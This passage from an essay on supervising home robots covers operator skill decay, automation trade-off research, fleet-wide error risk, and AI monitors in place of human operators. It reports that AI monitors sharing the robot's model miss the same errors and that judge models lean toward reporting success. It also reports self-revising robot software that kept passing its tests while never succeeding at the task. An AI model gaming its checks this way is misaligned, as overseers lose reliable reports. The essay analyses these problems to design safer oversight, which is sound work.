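Bainbridge also reported a concern that automated plants were relying on the skills of people who had once run them by hand, and that later operators would not have those skills. Home robot companies may be in the same position. Tau's operators now steer robots on every visit, but an operator hired in three years may never have steered one through a task such as clearing a table.

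Sharing operators across a fleet helps them stay in practice as the robots become more autonomous. If each robot needs a tenth as much help and each operator covers ten times as many robots, the operator takes as many calls as before. But the robots now handle the easy problems themselves, such as a towel caught on a drawer handle, so new operators have no simple calls to learn on.

### Whether more automation makes recovery worse

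In 2014, Linda Onnasch and colleagues combined 18 experiments that each compared at least two degrees of automation. A system has a higher degree of automation if it does more of a task or takes over later stages, such as choosing an action as well as analyzing the situation. The team ranked the conditions in each experiment by degree of automation and by results, then calculated rank correlations between the two, which run from −1 to 1.

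More automation was correlated with better performance while everything worked (0.51, from 16 experiments), but with worse performance when the automation failed and people had to take over (−0.34, from nine). It was also correlated with lower situation awareness (−0.29). This trade-off is called the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall farther. It was steepest when the automation went from analyzing a situation to choosing what to do about it, as when a home robot goes from telling the operator that a burner is on to deciding for itself where to put the pan. In the six experiments that included this change, the correlation with performance after a failure was −0.90, though only two of them appear to have measured this.

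In *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, Jamieson and Skraaning objected that most of the participants were students doing laboratory tasks. Only four of the 18 experiments used anyone else, such as air traffic controllers or airline pilots. They added their own experiment, with licensed nuclear plant operators in a full-scale simulator, and found little sign of the trade-off across these five experiments. The plant operators even had better situation awareness with more automation.

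Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, reported a test of the lumberjack predictions with expert operators in a full-scale simulator. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues replied in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* that the study did not properly test the effect. Jamieson and Skraaning stood by their doubts about the effect in *The Harder They Fall* (2020).

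The critics are right that results from students may not apply to professionals, and the meta-analysis team acknowledged having little data on real operators in complex settings. However, only one of the five experiments in the critics' comparison measured how people performed after taking over from failed automation. It found no effect, which is weak evidence that professionals would recover well.

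Remote operators of home robots fall somewhere between the two groups. They have more training than students in an experiment, but they work in unfamiliar kitchens, while plant operators know one control room thoroughly. The published evidence does not show how well they would recover from a robot's failure. A company should time its operators as they take over from a failing robot, and repeat the test whenever it greatly reduces their hands-on work.

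### Safer homes and more accidents

Suppose a robot gets into 2 dangerous situations per 1,000 hours and its operators stop 48% of them, the rate in the earlier example of staged tests. An improved robot gets into 0.2 per 1,000 hours, but its operators are out of practice and stop only 24% of them. Meanwhile, the company has grown from 100 robots to 1,000.

| | Earlier robot | Improved robot |
|---|---|---|
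| Dangerous events per 1,000 hours | 2 | 0.2 |
| Events that operators stop | 0.96 | 0.048 |
| Uncaught events | 1.04 | 0.15 |
| Uncaught events across the fleet, if each robot works 1,000 hours | 104 | 152 |

Each home now has about 85% fewer uncaught events per hour of work, although operators prevent only a twentieth as many as before. A household would be right to prefer the improved robot. Across the fleet, however, uncaught events rise by almost half because ten times as many robots are working. If operators had still stopped 48% of events, the fleet's total of uncaught events would have stayed at 104.

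A household may also use a better robot more. At two hours a day, the earlier robot would have about 0.76 uncaught events a year and the improved one 0.11. If the improved robot worked ten hours a day, it would have 0.55.

### Problems that grow as the robot improves

People give a robot riskier work once it has proved reliable. If it has washed dishes safely for six months, a resident may let it carry hot soup past a toddler. The number of dangerous events per hour could stay the same while the injuries get worse. Companies should therefore record dangerous events separately for each chore, because a robot's safety record in folding towels is no evidence that it can carry hot soup safely.

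When a robot rarely calls for help, its operator knows less about the situation when it does. Bainbridge describes plant operators who came in 15 to 30 minutes before taking over, to get a feel for what the process was doing, but a robot operator might have 15 seconds. The robot may also have been working alone for an hour, so a replay of the last few seconds would not explain why there are pans on the floor. The operator's screen should list what the resident asked for, which steps the robot has finished and what it decided, with a picture for each.

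An update can invalidate what operators and testers have learned about a robot. *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* describes an experiment in which restricting AI models to ready-made robot skills raised one model's success rate from 11% to 63% but cut a newer model's from 92% to 61%. Replacing the older model with the newer one under that restriction would therefore not have raised the success rate. Some robot software also revises its own tools and procedures, so its behavior can change without a release from the company. In a simulation with 123 rounds of such revisions, the changes kept passing their tests, but the robot never succeeded at the task they were intended for.

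Small physical changes also affect performance. The same roadmap reports a simulated test of eight robot controllers in which researchers varied details such as camera mounting, calibration and gripper pads. At the most severe setting, the average success rate fell from 93.2% to 50.9%. Replacing a camera during a repair could therefore make a well-tested robot unreliable.

One error can also reach many homes at once. Nguyen and colleagues give a nightly skill update as an example of what networked humanoids might share. If an update made the robots misread a type of burner knob found in 3% of homes, the error would reach 30 homes in a fleet of 1,000 overnight. Testing the update in 20 homes first would have a 54% chance of including none with that knob (0.97²⁰). Testing it in 100 would reduce that chance to 5%.

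Operators may be slow to recognize such an error, because each may get only one call about it. Zhai and colleagues found that recurring weaknesses were easier to see when one person observed many robots at the same time. A home service could get some of this benefit by having someone review the whole fleet's calls each day.

When robots call for help less often, managers will want to assign more of them to each operator. But the number of calls can also stay low if the robots fail without calling. If the robots turn out to be less reliable than their call rate suggested, the company can't quickly replace the experienced operators it has let go.

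### From steering to approving plans

In the newest systems, a general-purpose AI model decides what the robot should do next, which a remote operator often does today. *HomeBody* (Huh, Gu and colleagues, 2026) connected OpenAI's GPT Astra to a Unitree G1 humanoid in a kitchen that was new to the robot. The robot first explored the room, and the model built a 3D copy of it from the robot's images and laser scans. A person then made requests in ordinary language, including one to gather the coffee bags and throw away the cartons of spoiled milk and juice.

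The model chose each target and called a prepared skill, such as walking somewhere, picking something up or opening a drawer. When a skill failed, the model received the result and could choose again. The team did not train the system on that kitchen. In another demonstration, a person said they had forgotten their medicine, and the robot used images it had stored while exploring to find the right drawer.

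Huh and colleagues do not describe a remote operator, but if their robot's skills work, an operator would not need to steer the arm, though someone may still need to check the plan. The robot could open a drawer, grip a bottle and hand it over perfectly, yet bring the wrong medicine. An operator watching for collisions would not notice the mistake. If the service hides text to protect privacy, the operator could not read the label, so the resident would have to check it.

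*Envisioning Agentic Robotics* predicts the same change for home robots, with remote experts who would "approve exceptions rather than perform the work." The experts usually have time to do this because large AI models take several seconds to tens of seconds per decision. If a chore involves 24 decisions that take 20 seconds each, checking every decision for five seconds adds two minutes to the eight minutes of computing.

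However, checking everything would soon become a formality. An operator who has approved 200 sensible plans in a shift may approve the next one without reading it. Bainbridge raised the deeper problem that if a company uses a computer because it makes better decisions than a person, the person cannot verify each decision and can judge only whether it looks acceptable.

It would be better for the robot to ask for approval only when a mistake could injure someone or would be hard to undo, as with medicine, heat, stairs or throwing things away. For the most dangerous steps, the operator could choose an action before seeing the robot's choice, and a disagreement between them would be a good reason to pause. Onnasch and colleagues recommend keeping people involved in choosing actions where recovery from failure matters.

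The company cannot leave these refusals to the AI model. *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* cites a safety study in which six models refused 72% of requests given as text, but only 18% in trials where they controlled a real robot. A model that refuses a dangerous chore in writing may therefore still carry it out when controlling a robot.

### AI monitors in place of people

A company could also use a second AI system instead of a person to monitor the robot. The system would not become less attentive after half an hour, and it could monitor every home overnight. If it ran on the robot, no stranger would need to see the video. Automatic checking can also make the robot much better at its work. *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* describes an experiment in which navigation success fell almost to zero when researchers removed the component that checked results but kept the same AI model.

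A large AI model can interpret an unfamiliar scene that a small, fast detector would not recognize, but it may respond too late. In a simulated city that kept moving while the models reasoned, GPT-6 Astra took 7.7 seconds per decision on the hardest routes, and slower models collided more often. A robot walking toward a staircase needs a faster response, so fast detectors must still handle stairs and approaching people, while a large model checks for dangers that develop more slowly, such as a pan left on the heat.

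AI systems that judge a robot's work also tend to report success when the pictures are ambiguous. That bias is especially worrying if the monitor uses the same model as the robot. If the model mistakes a glass door for an open doorway, the robot will walk toward it and the monitor, making the same mistake, won't stop it.

Suppose a monitor catches 90% of dangers when its mistakes are independent of the robot's. With 0.2 dangerous events per 1,000 hours, it would leave 0.02 uncaught. But if half the events come from errors that the monitor shares and never catches, it would leave 0.11:

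0.2 × (0.5 × 0.10 + 0.5 × 1) = 0.11

That is more than five times as many, though still fewer than the 0.15 that remained with the inattentive operators in the earlier example. On these numbers, replacing those operators with the AI monitor would make each home safer. But about 90% of the remaining accidents would come from errors built into the shared model, which could recur in every home that uses it.

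The most direct remedy is to add a different kind of sensor, such as a heat sensor that can detect a hot burner even if both AI systems misread the camera image. Using another developer's model may also help, although two models trained on similar data could make the same mistakes. The company should test the monitor on dangers the robot has already failed to recognize, because a random selection would overstate how well the monitor catches what the robot misses.

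Bainbridge also asked who would notice when an alarm system stopped working. For an AI monitor, a simple answer is to send it a recording of a dangerous situation before each chore and keep the robot parked if the monitor doesn't respond.

### Reducing supervision one chore at a time

A company should not assign one level of autonomy to the whole robot. Jamieson and Skraaning cite a US aviation report on airlines that defined strict levels of cockpit automation but later dropped them because pilots combine autopilot features in ways that do not fit a single scale. Robots' performance also varies by task. Sunday Robotics reports 99.1% success at folding laundry in unfamiliar homes, according to *Envisioning Agentic Robotics*, while Figure's robots picked up all the toys in only 40% of runs.

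Each chore can instead move through these stages separately.

| Stage | Operator's job | Evidence needed to move on |
|---|---|---|
| Steering | Controls the robot with software assistance | The robot completes the chore in mock homes and passes tests of protective stops and lost connections |
| One-to-one watching | Watches one robot and can take over | The fleet does the chore for 6,000 hours without a dangerous event, or about 9,500 with one |
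| Plan approval | Approves risky steps while an AI monitor watches | The monitor catches staged dangers, including ones the robot missed, and reviewers find almost no silent failures |
| On-call assistance | Answers requests | Operators pass surprise takeover tests, and unanswered requests leave the robot in a safe state |
| No live human watching | Reviews samples of recordings | Reviews continue to support the earlier results |

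If no event occurs in 6,000 hours, the rule of three gives 95% confidence that the true rate is below 0.5 per 1,000 hours. Events that the operator stopped also count, because the purpose is to learn what the robot would do alone. For chores that could cause serious burns, the company should set a lower maximum event rate and collect more hours of data.

Hours spent folding laundry cannot substitute for experience with hot pans, so the two are counted separately. If 100 robots each fold laundry for an hour a day, they reach 6,000 hours in two months, but if each works near a stove for five minutes a day, they need about two years to reach the same total there.

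At an hour a day, a single home would take more than 16 years to provide this much evidence, so the evidence that a chore is generally safe has to come from the whole fleet. An operator can then watch the first ten or so runs in each new home to find out what is different there, such as an unusual stove, a single step between rooms or a dog that takes food from the dishwasher. A family with a toddler might keep one-to-one supervision for a chore that their neighbor's robot does with an operator only on call.

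Supervision should return to a closer stage under any of these conditions:

- A dangerous event occurs. The chore goes back a stage in every home that uses the same software until the company finds the cause.
- The robot gets a new AI model, a software update or a replacement part that affects how it sees or moves. The robot repeats its tests before the chore moves forward again.
- The household changes, for example because a baby starts crawling or a resident begins to fall.
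- Operators or AI monitors miss more staged dangers than they did when the company approved the current stage.

The software should make these changes automatically, because a manager who has to pay for extra watching has a reason to wait. The company also needs a way to suspend the chore for a few days, when families can load their own dishwashers. If 300 robots are loading dishwashers at seven in the evening, returning them to one-to-one watching takes 300 operators, more than a company with on-call staff will have.

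The company also needs a rule for deciding when to adopt an update. *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* cites a study in which accepting every revision the software generated made the robot system worse, while accepting only revisions that beat the current version improved it. The company should compare versions on chores that the developers did not use to create the update, and keep the old version ready to restore.

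#### Keeping operators in practice

Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the process by hand for a short period in each shift. A robot operator could steer the robot through a chore it no longer needs help with, in a mock home or a household that has agreed to it. Fifteen minutes a shift costs $6.25 at the $25 hourly rate used earlier. New operators have no existing skills to maintain, so they should spend longer steering before they take calls.

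If hands-on time is impractical, Bainbridge recommended simulators, which must closely resemble the real equipment to train fast, accurate responses. Simulators can't reproduce unknown faults, so training should also cover general methods. For example, an operator might practice checking what supports a heavy object before moving it, which would help with both a broken shelf and a jammed drawer. The company should time these exercises and take operators off dangerous calls if their performance falls.

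Making the robot fail more often to keep operators alert would be a mistake, because Bainbridge warned that they would stop trusting the system.

### When to end live watching

As dangerous events become rarer, live watching costs more for each one that an operator stops. At $25 an hour, one-to-one watching in the earlier example costs about $26,000 per event stopped, rising to about $520,000 with the improved robot. The company could probably prevent more injuries by spending that money on better sensors or by running the arms more slowly. Residents would also no longer have a stranger watching them in their kitchen.

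The improved robot's operators stop about one dangerous event every 21,000 hours. If their unnecessary interventions cause accidents of similar severity more often than that, the household would be safer without the operators.

But these figures depend on operators stopping only 24% of dangers, and better-trained operators who watched for shorter periods might stop more. People can also recognize some dangers that the robot and its AI monitor both misunderstand. And much of the evidence that a robot is reliable comes from people watching it. When they leave, near misses may go unnoticed and unrecorded, so the robot can appear to improve.

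The argument for ending live supervision is strongest for chores such as folding laundry, in which the robot moves slowly, handles soft objects and can stop at any time. When a robot carries hot food or uses stairs near someone who cannot move away quickly, I would keep a person watching well after the average accident rate has fallen, because an error shared by many robots could cause severe injuries in many homes. *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* found no report of a robot holding a continuing responsibility without human repair in an unstructured place such as a home, so companies have little experience of what goes wrong after months without supervision.

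Even after people stop watching the robots live, they should review a sample of the work. If 1,000 robots each work two hours a day, watching recordings of 1% of that time takes 20 hours of staff time and costs $500 a day, or 25 cents per robot-hour. Reviewers could find a mistake that is spreading through the fleet, though too late to protect the first households it affects.
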